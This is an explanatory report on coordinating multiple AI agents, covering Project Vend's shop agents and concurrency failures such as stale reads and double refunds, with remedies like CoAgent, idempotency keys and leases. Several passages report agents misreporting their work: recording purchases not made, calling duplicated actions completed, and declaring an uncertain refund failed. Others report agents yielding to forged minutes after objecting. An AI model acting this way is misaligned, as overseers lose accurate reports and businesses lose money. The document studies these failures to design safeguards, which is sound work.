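One incident fits this explanation well. An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Under Seymour's terms, the employee would buy 400 pounds of onions directly from a supplier, and the two sides would settle any difference from $0.65 a pound. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

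A shared blind spot explains why a supervisor misses an error, but not why it drops an objection it has already made. The explanation therefore fits the forged minutes and the discounts less well. Both agents saw the problem with the minutes and then gave way, and Seymour at first objected to the discounts.

Research on other tasks supports part of Anthropic's explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. A manager model from another company might therefore catch more mistakes, but how many more is uncertain. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found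 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families makes errors less correlated but does not shrink the models' common blind spot.

The result of a review depends on the reviewer's powers as well as its model. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, had one agent choose among seven options under a strict rule and a second agent review the choice. With full power to overrule, reviewers on each of two small models replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. When Ali allowed a replacement only if the reviewer's record proved that the original choice broke the rule and the new one did not, all 96 correct choices were kept.

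The equivalent for Seymour would have been software that kept Seymour's authority in place until one of the four named people confirmed the meeting. On a second set of tasks, such a gate blocked many useful changes to choices that obeyed the rule but were not the best available. An equally strict gate in a shop would block some exceptions that a sensible manager would grant.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to fixed procedures. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Prices and waits increased, but the quotes became more realistic. Clothius also did better than Seymour, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division between merchandise and food. Clothius had its own products to sell and did not have to persuade Claudius. Its results were still mixed. The Decoder, reading Anthropic's charts, reports margins above 40%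 on stress balls and a 50% loss on branded hats.

This evidence doesn't show what caused the shop's recovery. There was no second shop without a manager to compare it with, the models, tools and instructions all changed during the experiment, and Anthropic's employees grew tired of haggling. The newsroom trial has the same problem, because Seymour and the better model were introduced at the same time. Both models are now long out of date.

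### What Andon Labs found in 2026

By mid-2026, Andon Labs had moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each run by a lead agent with sub-agents for tasks such as purchasing and logistics. Petersson said the original vending machine had done so well that it became "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He acknowledged in a conference talk that the larger businesses were mostly doing poorly (Petersson, 2026, *Vending-Bench*). The café's first agent, which ran on Google's Gemini, accepted a 99% discount. Its replacement, which ran on GPT-5.5, was harder to manipulate but also turned down an influencer's offer of publicity that Petersson thought might have been worth taking.

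Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead when journalists at Fortune tested it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Seymour also rejected its forgery at first. Vendo then lost track of several orders among dozens of simultaneous requests and recorded purchases it had not made. Written rules also did not ensure that an agent would apply them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, forgot its own policy and needed a reminder before dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

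Petersson points out that a single real business can show that a failure happens but not how often. Andon Labs now copies a business's records and its agent's history at a chosen moment, then runs the copy forward many times in simulation. It has replayed one harmful song request to a radio-station agent this way, 25 times on each of four models. The same method could replay the forged minutes with and without a manager, to provide the comparison that Project Vend lacks.

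According to Backlund, Seymour and Claudius worked better together on a newer Sonnet model. Seymour took over new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and no longer quoted such low prices. Clearer roles may have helped, since both agents still ran on the same model, but that model had also improved.

The agents could still both try to buy the same item. Seymour once told Claudius not to buy something because Seymour would order it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and did not read the message until the order had gone through. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions, but a chat message cannot stop a checkout already under way. To prevent the conflict, the purchasing software would have had to reserve the item for one agent before either could start.

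## Two agents changing the same computing cluster

Seymour's message came too late because Claudius had already started the checkout. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed a similar clash between two agents on a computing cluster, then replayed it under four control methods.

A computing cluster is a group of machines that run an organisation's software together. Here, a program called Kubernetes managed the cluster. For each service, it keeps a record called a deployment, which specifies which packaged version of the software (the image) to run and how many copies. If an agent changes the image in that record, Kubernetes replaces the running copies. The deployments are therefore shared state, and a change to one takes effect immediately.

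### Both agents report success

A faulty update has put a bad image on several services of a sample hotel-booking application. A repair agent must find every affected service and restore the correct image. This task comes from AIOpsLab, a set of faults from Microsoft Research for testing agents.

At the same time, a release agent is preparing a canary release of geo, one of these services. This is a trial in which a separate deployment will later receive a small share of the real traffic, so that any fault reaches only a few users. The agent has to read which image geo uses, then create a deployment called geo-canary with the same image and, for now, no running copies.

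| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update is in place | geo and two other services have the bad image |
| before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists all deployments | It finds three to fix |
| 4.5 s | The release agent reads geo's image | It gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | The release agent creates geo-canary | The canary has the bad image, and the repair agent's list does not include it |
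| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes its three services | geo has the good image, but the canary still has the bad one |

Both agents then report success. No alarm goes off, because the canary has no running copies. The fault would appear only when the release begins and users reach the bad version.

This could not have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. If the repair had run first, the canary would have copied the good image. If the release had run first, the repair agent would have found the canary and fixed it along with the other three deployments.

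Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently. This is convincing up to 8.2 seconds, because every read returned the current value and every change was based on information that was still true. It is less convincing after that, when the repair agent's final check listed geo-canary and the agent decided that this new deployment was outside the incident. A careful engineer would probably have checked which image the deployment used.

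### Stale reads, lost updates and serial orders

The run contains two stale reads. The repair agent's list is out of date from 6.1 seconds, and the release agent's value for geo's image is out of date from 8.2 seconds. LLM agents are prone to stale reads because a value stays unchanged in the context until the agent reads the record again or receives a message about the change.

A lost update occurs when two agents read the same version of a record, each changes a different part, and each saves the whole record, so the second save erases the first agent's change. For example, one agent corrects a customer's delivery address while another adds a phone number. If the agent adding the phone number saves last, it restores the old address. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from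 ByteDance.

Serializability rules out both problems. Lyu and colleagues define an execution as serializable if the agents could have run one at a time, in some order, with every read returning the same result and every record ending in the same state.

Database software can check for this by working out which agent would have to come first. If one agent reads a value and another then changes it, the reader must come first because it saw the old value. If one agent reads or overwrites a value that another has written, the earlier writer must come first.

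In the canary run, the release agent read geo's image before the repair agent changed it, so the release agent must come first. But the repair agent listed the deployments before the release agent added one, so the repair agent must also come first. These requirements form a loop that no order can satisfy. A run without such a loop is always serializable. Some runs with a loop still end correctly, but this one did not.

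### Why separate things to write do not help

A common precaution is to give each agent its own things to change. According to Lyu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code tells the agents in a team to work on different files. This prevents lost updates, since no two agents save the same file.

The two agents on the cluster already met this condition, because the repair agent changed only existing deployments and the release agent only created a new one. The conflict was between what one agent read and what the other wrote. An idempotency key, which stops a repeated action from taking effect twice, would also not have helped, because neither agent repeated an action.

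*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of four agents on a programming project who each write their own document and consult a shared description of a database. Two of them read that the database is PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite, a different kind of database. The first two hand in work written for PostgreSQL, which the project no longer uses, and no error appears.

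The S-Bus software prevents this by recording which version of each document an agent has fetched. When the agent tries to save its work, S-Bus checks whether any of those documents has changed since. If one has, S-Bus rejects the save, and the agent has to read the new version and try again. In one test, 590 of 639 saves were based on an outdated view without this check, compared with none of 638 with it.

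However, S-Bus can check only the reads it detects. In Khan's main test, it detected just 26.1% of what agents referred to at a given step, largely because agents reuse material they fetched earlier. Keeping the record of reads for a whole session raises the share, but Khan's corrected estimate is still below 70%.

The timing of a check also matters. A check on geo when the release agent created the canary would have found nothing wrong, since the repair agent did not change geo until two seconds later. Kubernetes has its own version check, which *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists among similar mechanisms in other systems. It can reject a change to a record that somebody else has changed since the agent read it. It would have allowed both agents' changes here, because nobody else had changed the three records that the repair agent fixed, and the canary was new. To catch the conflict,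 the software would have to check the repair agent's whole list before the repair, or check the release agent's reads again at the end of its task.

### Minutes of inference

The same conflicts occur in databases, but a typical database transaction takes milliseconds. An LLM agent may generate text for seconds or minutes between reading a record and acting, and other agents can change the record in that time.

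Suppose other agents change a record at random times, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that it changes is about 1 in 12,000 during a 50-millisecond transaction and about 18% during two minutes of inference. If the agent relies on ten such records, the chance that at least one changes in those two minutes is about 86%.

Agents often read far more than ten values before they act. For example, they list a whole cluster or search an entire code base, although only a few of the values will affect what they do.

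### Four remedies on the same case

Lyu and colleagues ran the repair and the release under each remedy, and once with no coordination.

| Method | Total time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 31.8 s | bad |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | good |
| Locking | 53.1 s | good |
| Optimistic validation with restart | 63.7 s | good |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | good |

**Running in sequence** is the simplest remedy. It needs only a queue, but the company gains no time from having two agents.

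**Locking** makes agents wait for each other. Under the standard method, two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and keeps both locks until it finishes. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same record, but no agent can change the record while another holds one.

Both agents began by reading many records, so each held shared locks on records that the other needed to change. The repair agent could not change geo because the release agent had read it. The release agent could not create the canary because the repair agent had locked the whole list of deployments. After about 16 seconds, each was waiting for the other, a deadlock. The software stopped the release agent and discarded its work. After restarting, the release agent had to wait again for the repair to finish. It spent about 21 seconds waiting in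 total, and the run took slightly longer than if the agents had worked one after the other.

Locks work even less well when the agents have to manage them. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Agents with equal roles shared a file that recorded who was doing what, and they had to lock the file before changing it. Some failed to release the lock, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have.

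**Optimistic validation** lets agents work without locks and checks for conflicts when they finish. If other agents have changed anything an agent read, the software rejects its work and makes it start again. The release agent had read the whole cluster at the start, so each of the three repairs counted as a conflict. The agent lost about 32 seconds of work and rebuilt the canary from scratch, although only the image was wrong.

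CoAgent passes every agent's tool calls through one layer of software. It assigns the agents a fixed order when they start. In this case, the repair agent came first. The agents then run at the same time, and CoAgent is designed to make the result match what they would have produced by running one at a time in that order.

CoAgent shows each agent only its own changes and those of agents earlier in the order. The repair agent is therefore right to ignore the canary, which does not exist yet in this order. When an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice to the later agent's context. Notices never go from a later agent to an earlier one, because two agents that notified each other could keep correcting each other's work without end.

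In this run, the repair agent's change to geo took effect at 15.7 seconds, and CoAgent notified the release agent. At its next step, the release agent read geo again, recognised that only the canary's image depended on the old value, and used one command to replace that image. It finished the correction 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's change. Under optimistic validation, redoing the work took about 29 seconds.

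### Undoing a change that came too early

An agent later in the order may also change a record before an earlier agent does. Suppose a service has two running copies, and the first agent is supposed to add one copy before the second doubles the number. The service should end up with six copies. If the second agent acts first, it doubles two to four, and the first agent then makes it five.

CoAgent corrects this with an undo action, an operation registered in advance that reverses an earlier change. It undoes the doubling, which leaves two copies, then adds one to make three and doubles again to make six. The software can do this without a model's output because it already has the order of the changes and the undo action.

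Each CoAgent tool has a preparation step that saves the information needed to undo a change before the tool makes it. For a database deletion, this step copies the database's structure and rows, because nobody can reconstruct them from the delete command. CoAgent discards the copy when the agent has finished and no further undo is possible.

### Results on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten pairs of tasks, running each pair ten times under each method. Half the pairs were cluster repairs, and the rest were office tasks such as changing customer records, calendars and project plans. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model.

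With no coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a state that could have resulted from running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. The original tasks never competed for the same record, so Lyu and colleagues wrote a second task for each one, designed to cause a conflict. The 13% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents conflict in practice.

Locking and optimistic validation made the results much more reliable but lost nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they worked in sequence. Optimistic validation led to 0.95 restarts per trial, and the agents worked at 0.93 times the speed of working in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that its provider charges for).

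CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence and used 15% more tokens, but its share of correct results was about 5 percentage points lower. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate of these misjudgments could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

The classical methods look better in Khan's *Verified Detection*. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Optimistic validation, which checks an agent's reads before accepting its changes, added only about 8% on one workload. Khan used different tasks, and restarts add much overhead only if conflicts are frequent. A company whose agents rarely touch the same record may therefore do well enough with optimistic validation.

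### CoAgent's assumptions, and why payments must wait

Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's result matches the fixed order, provided that three assumptions hold:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, in whatever order the tasks came.
- Every action goes through a registered tool that declares what it reads and changes, and an agent deals with a notice before it does anything else.
- An agent that receives a notice judges correctly which of its actions the change affects, and corrects exactly those.

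The five failed trials broke the last assumption. The second assumption excludes the ordinary command line, because an agent can use it to change almost anything without declaring the change. Somebody therefore has to build the declared tools, and CoAgent gives this job to a separate agent that may read the system but not change it. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks, this agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them could change the cluster, and the agent found a working undo action for each. A worker agent with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with the command line. This shows that such tools are practical to build, but the tasks ran one at a time, so they did not test conflicts between agents.

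The proof also applies only once every agent has finished and has dealt with all its notices. Before that, the system can be in a state that no order would produce. In the CoAgent run above, the canary had the bad image until the release agent corrected it, which did no harm because the canary had no running copies. A wrong invoice, however, might reach the customer before an agent corrects it.

Payments and sent emails cannot be undone. Charging the customer $200 to reverse the refund on invoice 4417, for example, would not undo it, because the customer would see both transactions and might already have spent the money. CoAgent therefore holds these actions until every agent earlier in the order has finished, since any of those agents could still change something the action depends on. With the billing agent first, the refund would wait until that agent could no longer revise the invoice.

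### How many coordination failures are really concurrency failures?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that many failures blamed on poor coordination or communication are in fact conflicts over shared state. In one example, an agent sends out a plan and a second agent sends a correction, but a third has already begun to follow the original plan. Every message was clear, but the correction arrived too late, which makes the problem look like a failure to communicate. They limit the claim to systems in which agents share information that can change while a model is reasoning.

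*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compares two setups in which a manager agent divided a programming project among several engineer agents. In the first, the engineers all worked in the same folder, and the manager told them to stay out of each other's files. In the second, each engineer had a separate copy of the project, and the manager merged finished work into the main version. An engineer whose changes conflicted with the main version had to resolve the conflict.

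On PaperBench, a benchmark where agents reproduce the main contributions of a research paper, the engineers with separate copies scored 63.3% and those with a shared folder scored 55.5%. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding a second engineer in a shared folder made the result slightly worse. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team with separate copies cost about twice as much as the single agent and took slightly longer.

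Yang and colleagues do not mention the results on Geng and Neubig's other benchmark, Commit0-Lite, where agents write software libraries. The single agent scored 53.1% there, the team with a shared folder 56.1% and the isolated team 59.1%. Isolation helped on both benchmarks, but a shared folder did not always make a team worse than one agent. Geng and Neubig suggest that the libraries' clear file structure made the work easier to divide.

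We can test the claim on a particular failure by asking whether it would still have happened if the agents had taken turns. Serializability guarantees only that the result is one the agents could have produced by taking turns in some order. If every order gives a bad result, better synchronisation cannot help.

Making agents take turns would not prevent several of the failures in earlier sections. The retention agent and the revenue agent on invoice 4417 took turns and still sent the customer contradictory notices. The five service agents that exceeded the $40 cap answered their tickets one after another. Seymour and Claudius accepted the forged board minutes after a long conversation in which neither had outdated information. But the two agents that each refunded $200 would have paid only once if they had taken turns.

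Geng and Neubig's own runs include a failure to divide the work well. On a library called minitorch, two isolated teams had the same separate copies and merging procedure, but one passed 34.3% of the tests and the other only 8.7%. The second team's manager never assigned anyone to a file on which much of the rest depended.

Cursor's engineers also found that better synchronisation was not enough. They replaced the locks with optimistic validation, which was simpler and more robust, but accountability was still unclear. The agents all had equal roles. They chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts. Lin reports that most of the coordination problems disappeared after Cursor introduced planner agents, which create tasks, and worker agents, which complete them.

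Synchronisation can even preserve disagreements between agents. Khan had several agents write to the same document. Without S-Bus, later saves erased earlier ones, and a judge model found contradictions in 85.6% of the results. With S-Bus, every contribution survived, and the judge found contradictions in 100% of the results. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only where each agent writes its own document.

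### The figures behind the claim

Yang and colleagues also give figures for how common concurrency failures are, but these are weaker evidence. They attribute 67.1% of failures in one benchmark, *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), to missing synchronisation and conflicting states. *Silo-Bench* gave each agent part of a dataset and asked the group to compute something from all of it, such as the largest number.

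The 67.1% is the sum of two overlapping figures. In 37.2% of the 301 runs that Liu and colleagues classified, which include successful runs, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. In 29.9%, the agents did not agree on an answer. Both problems occurred in 67 runs, so 135 runs, or 45%, had at least one of them.

Some of these failures fit the claim. One agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, and software that made it wait for the rest might have prevented the error. But the agents' data never changed during a run, so none of it could become stale. In 28.6% of runs, agents received everything they needed and still calculated the answer incorrectly. Most of these runs also had one of the first two problems. Liu and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the position paper, conclude that the main difficulty is combining information correctly.

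Yang and colleagues similarly attribute MAST's whole category of inter-agent misalignment to stale reads and inconsistent state, although some failures in that category can also happen to an agent working alone. Khan's *Verified Detection* instead treats the MAST failures as a different class from concurrency failures, which it says are largely absent from such lists because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state. Khan's view fits the MAST categories better.

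Nobody has yet measured how common these conflicts are in companies. In Khan's tests, agents used outdated values in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the workloads at both extremes to produce those results, so the range mainly shows how much the rate depends on whether agents use the same records at the same time. Yang and colleagues are right that designers should ask early whether agents will do this, but their evidence does not show that it causes most coordination failures.

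### From peer agents to specialists under an orchestrator

CoAgent's definition of a correct result applies to peer agents with separate tasks, and Lyu and colleagues explicitly exclude a parent agent's subagents. Each of the ten workloads involved only two agents. The same conflicts can still occur under an orchestrator when two specialist agents use the same system at once.

Khan gives a hypothetical example from travel booking. A flight agent reads that a trip begins on 14 June and starts to draft the reservation. Before it finishes, the customer changes the date to 21 June through another agent, but the flight agent books the flight for 14 June anyway. An orchestrator can prevent this only if it knows about the change and can still stop the booking.

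An orchestrator has an advantage over peer agents because its plan already puts the tasks in order. Geng and Neubig's manager assigned each task only after the team had completed and merged everything that task depended on. CoAgent needs a fixed order at the start, which an orchestrator could supply.

Specialists working on one request also have to act in the right order. Serializability allows any order, which makes sense for unrelated tasks. But suppose the payments agent handles invoice 4417 before the billing agent corrects it. The payments agent finds that nothing is owed and pays nothing. The billing agent then lowers the invoice, and the customer never receives the $200. The run is serializable because the agents took turns, but the customer's request still fails.

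Information can also become stale after one agent passes it to another. CoAgent tracks what agents read and change through tools, so if a contract changes after the contract agent has reported its terms, CoAgent might notify that agent. Somebody would still have to tell the orchestrator and every specialist that received the copied terms.

Sending every agent the full document again would solve this but use many tokens. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, calculates that sending a plan of 8,192 tokens to five agents at each of 50 steps uses about two million tokens. In simulations, telling agents that their copy was out of date and letting them fetch the new version when they needed it used 84% to 95% fewer tokens. The simulations did not test whether real agents would fetch it.

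Separate copies worked well for Geng and Neubig's engineers, since agents can merge copies of a program later. They are no use for a payment ledger or a running cluster. A customer, for example, has only one real balance. Temporary errors are also easier to tolerate in software. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor's agents became much slower when every change had to be completely correct before they saved it. Cursor now accepts a small, steady number of errors, which other agents soon fix. A company cannot treat refunds this way, because a mistaken refund may reach the customer before any agent notices.

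## One order refunded twice

In this constructed example, a customer buys two desk lamps from an online shop for $80, and both arrive broken. The customer reports this in the shop's chat and, to be safe, also disputes the $80 charge through a billing form. The orchestrator gives the chat message to a support agent and the form to a billing agent.

Both agents can use the shop's refund tool. It takes an order number and an amount, sends the money, and adds the amount to a "refunded" field on the order. It does not check whether the shop has already refunded the order.

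### Two agents, one claim

| Time | Agent | Action | "Refunded" field afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:20 | Support | Reads order 7302 | $0 |
| 10:00:35 | Billing | Finds the charge and reads order 7302 | $0 |
| 10:01:10 | Support | Refunds $80 for broken goods | $80 |
| 10:01:40 | Billing | Refunds $80 to settle the dispute | $160 |

The $0 that the billing agent relied on was a stale read from 10:01:10 onwards. Each agent then reports a completed task, and the orchestrator sees two different requests, both resolved. The shop has paid the customer's single claim twice, whereas in the experiment with five service agents, several different credits added up to too much.

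### One claim, one lost reply

The shop can make the same mistake without the billing form. Suppose the customer only uses the chat:

1. The support agent asks the refund tool to send $80.
2. The tool sends the money, but its reply gets lost on the network.
3. After 30 seconds, the agent's software reports a timeout.
4. The agent tells the orchestrator that the refund failed.
5. The orchestrator delegates the refund again, to a support agent with an empty context.
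6. That agent sends another $80.

The mistake is in step 4. A timeout means no answer came, so the agent did not know whether the customer had been paid. It nevertheless reported that the refund had failed, and the next agent had only that report.

A careful second agent would read the order before refunding it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this kind of check works in a simulated office with six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li's software disrupted one of the agent's actions in a chosen way, then counted duplicates from a complete record of what the agent's actions had done. Each of the 25,930 runs used a single agent.

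When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked first and found that the work was done. But when the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked too early and found nothing. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs. The agents saw no error in that case, so they had no reason to check.

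Waiting before the check does not reliably prevent a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a slow request created one. Almost all of them were checking records that take time to update, and they timed the wait from the error, with no way to know when the original request took effect.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem unless the maximum delay is known. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within time T if the first request never went through, which means it must send a second request within T. Now suppose the first request did go through but takes effect only after a delay longer than T + λ, where λ is the time the record takes to update. Until then, the agent sees what it would have seen if the request had failed, so it sends the second request and both take effect.

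Being able to check can even make agents overconfident. They repeated 28% to 31% of the actions they could check, compared with 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened.

An orchestrator is unlikely to learn about the duplicate from its specialists. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that the orchestrator's software check with the service that carries out the action before resubmitting anything. This check would catch the lost reply in the lamp example, but it would catch a slow request only if the service also lists requests in progress.

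Software below the agent can also repeat a request by itself. When Li added automatic retries of the kind many programs use by default, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026. An agent service accepted a request and started work, but a server between the sender and the service returned an error to the sender. Eight seconds later, the sender sent the identical request again. The developers' fix, released the same day, recognises identical requests from the same sender for 30 seconds and returns the original response.

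### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but sending the customer $80 is not. An idempotency key can make a payment safe to repeat. The key is an identifier that the caller sends with the request, and the receiving system carries out only the first request with that key.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payment provider handles repeated requests. In version 1 of its API, Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns the same response to any later request with that key. If the later request has different details, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error. Stripe suggests random keys, which work well when one program keeps the key and reuses it. With several agents, whether the key prevents a second refund depends on who creates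 it and when.

| Key | Two agents, one claim | Retry after a lost reply |
|---|---|---|
| New for every call | $160 | $160 |
| One per delegated task, kept across retries | $160 | $80 |
| One per order and claim | $80 | $80 |

**A new key for every call** does not prevent duplicates, because the payment system treats the retry as an unrelated request. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* describes key generation as the step most teams get wrong, typically by creating a new random key or timestamp for the retry. In Li's tests, agents resent slow requests with their original keys 432 times and never caused a duplicate. Two agents changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and each caused a duplicate. When Li made every service accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% with no other change.

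Having software attach the key is safer than letting a model choose it, because a model's choice can depend on how the keys are labelled. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key for a timed-out request and, in some trials, also showed them an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials when the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, so not all current models have this weakness.

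Using the same key for the whole task prevents a second refund when a reply is lost. The orchestrator creates the key when it first delegates the refund and includes it in every later handoff of that task, as AWS recommends. The second support agent then sends the same key and receives the saved response to the first refund.

An idempotency key does not help when two agents handle one claim, because the orchestrator delegated two tasks, each with its own key. AWS suggests computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the content of the request. The chat message and the billing form differ in at least two of these. The formula in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also includes the agent's identifier and a time period. With that formula, even a retry of the same task would cause a second refund if the orchestrator gave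 it to a different agent.

A key made from the order number and the claim, such as "7302, lamps arrived broken", can prevent both double payments. Both agents would produce the same key, and the payment system would carry out only the first request. If the billing agent then asked for $85 with that key, to include postage, Stripe would reject the request instead of paying again.

The receiving system must also compare keys across all runs. The software in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses keys such as "refund" plus the order number, but it checks for duplicates only within a single run so that unrelated runs cannot block each other. If the shop processed the chat and the form as separate runs, both refunds would go through. In an example from *Mnemosyne* (2026), an agent tries to charge a $250 hotel deposit twice by changing only the key it sends to the payment provider. The software rejects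 the second charge because both charges are for the same payment obligation.

### Where the claim key fails

Suppose the customer at first reports only one broken lamp, and the shop refunds $40. That evening the customer finds that the second lamp is broken too, and is owed another $40. The order, reason and amount are the same, so the key is too. The payment system returns its saved response from the first refund without sending any more money, and the agent tells the customer that the second refund is on its way.

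*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that identifying actions by their content can block legitimate repeats in this way. Adding the item number to the key would separate the two lamps. But if both agents wrote only "damaged", two legitimate payments for the same lamp would still share a key, such as a discount for a scratch and a later refund for a faulty switch.

The opposite error occurs when two agents describe one claim differently. If the support agent writes "arrived broken" and the billing agent writes "charge disputed", they produce two keys and the customer receives both refunds, $160 in total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that a stable key does not prevent the same money from being spent twice under different keys.

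A better method is to give the claim a number before any agent starts work. The orchestrator looks for open claims on order 7302 and gives both specialists the same claim number to use in the key. It still has to decide whether the chat message and the form concern the same problem. The customer loses a refund if it merges two separate complaints, and the shop pays twice if it treats one complaint as two. The shop could send every second claim on an order to a human, which would take staff time but might be practical if such claims are rare.

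Keys also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and in Chargebee's billing system they last only 30 minutes (*Idempotent requests*). Once a key has expired, the second lamp's refund would go through, but so would a duplicate of the first. The shop therefore needs its own lasting record of claims.

An idempotency key does not prevent a double refund when the customer also disputes the payment with their bank, because the bank does not send the shop's key and Stripe cannot use it to match the dispute to the refund. According to Stripe's *How disputes work*, cardholders can typically open a dispute within 120 days of the payment. Stripe then immediately takes the disputed amount from the shop and blocks refunds outside the dispute process until the dispute is over. For bank debits, Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* warns that the customer may be credited twice if the shop issues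 a refund while the bank starts a dispute. A billing agent could first check the field, described in Stripe's *The Dispute object*, that shows whether a disputed payment is still refundable, but this helps only if the dispute has already reached Stripe.

### Conditional writes

A conditional write is a change that a system makes only if a stated condition holds at that moment. With one, the refund tool would pay the $80 only if the "refunded" field is still $0, and would set the field to $80 in the same step. This prevents both double payments, even if the first request is slow, because the field already shows $80 when the later request arrives.

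This condition would also block the legitimate second refund of $40. The tool could instead cap total refunds at $80, which would allow two refunds of $40. But it would also allow two refunds of $40 for the same lamp, because the cap limits the loss but doesn't detect duplicates.

Stripe already enforces a limit of this kind by rejecting any refund that would bring the total refunded above the original charge. If the lamps were the customer's only purchase and all refunds went through Stripe, the second $80 refund would fail regardless of its key. If the lamps were part of a $200 purchase, both refunds would go through.

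A conditional write is harder to build when the order is in the shop's database but another company sends the money. The software has to record the refund before paying it. If it crashes between the two steps, the order shows a refund that the customer never received.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a related problem by losing or delaying the receiving system's response. Three simpler designs each repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full design never did. The researchers then removed only the step that compares records with the receiving system after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 99 trials they observed on Windows, the software could not tell whether the action had happened. A shop in that position would not know whether the customer had received the refund.

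### Leases

A lease gives one agent the exclusive right to work on a record for a limited time. If the support agent took a ten-minute lease on order 7302, the billing agent would have to wait. Unlike an ordinary lock, a lease expires by itself, so a crashed agent cannot block the order forever.

Choosing how long a lease should last is difficult. If an agent crashes while holding a long lease, the customer has to wait for it to expire. With a short lease, the support agent might still be working when it expires, and the billing agent could start and pay as well. To prevent this, the payment system would have to reject requests from an agent whose lease has expired. A lease also doesn't prevent a second refund after a lost reply, because the second support agent can obtain a new lease and pay again.

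*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes leases in use at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product and employs all four authors. Five agents plan, write, review and release the company's software. They read and write shared records on GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, instead of sending each other messages.

Pang and colleagues list duplicate effects as a recurring problem in their work. When a scheduler restarts an interrupted task, the agent may open a second pull request (a proposed code change), deploy the same software again or send conflicting notifications. To prevent this, each agent reads the current state, takes a lease and checks whether the effect already exists before it acts. It also labels its records with the task, the phase and the exact version so a later run can recognise them.

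An agent claims a lease by writing a record that the others are supposed to respect. This is not a true lock, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge, because two agents can still act at the same time if both check for a record before either writes one. They examined 50 records from three days of work, 17 of them for phases or leases, but did not interrupt agents on purpose or measure how often duplicates occurred. Their account is good evidence that a working company had to deal with duplicates, but it does not show how well the remedy works.

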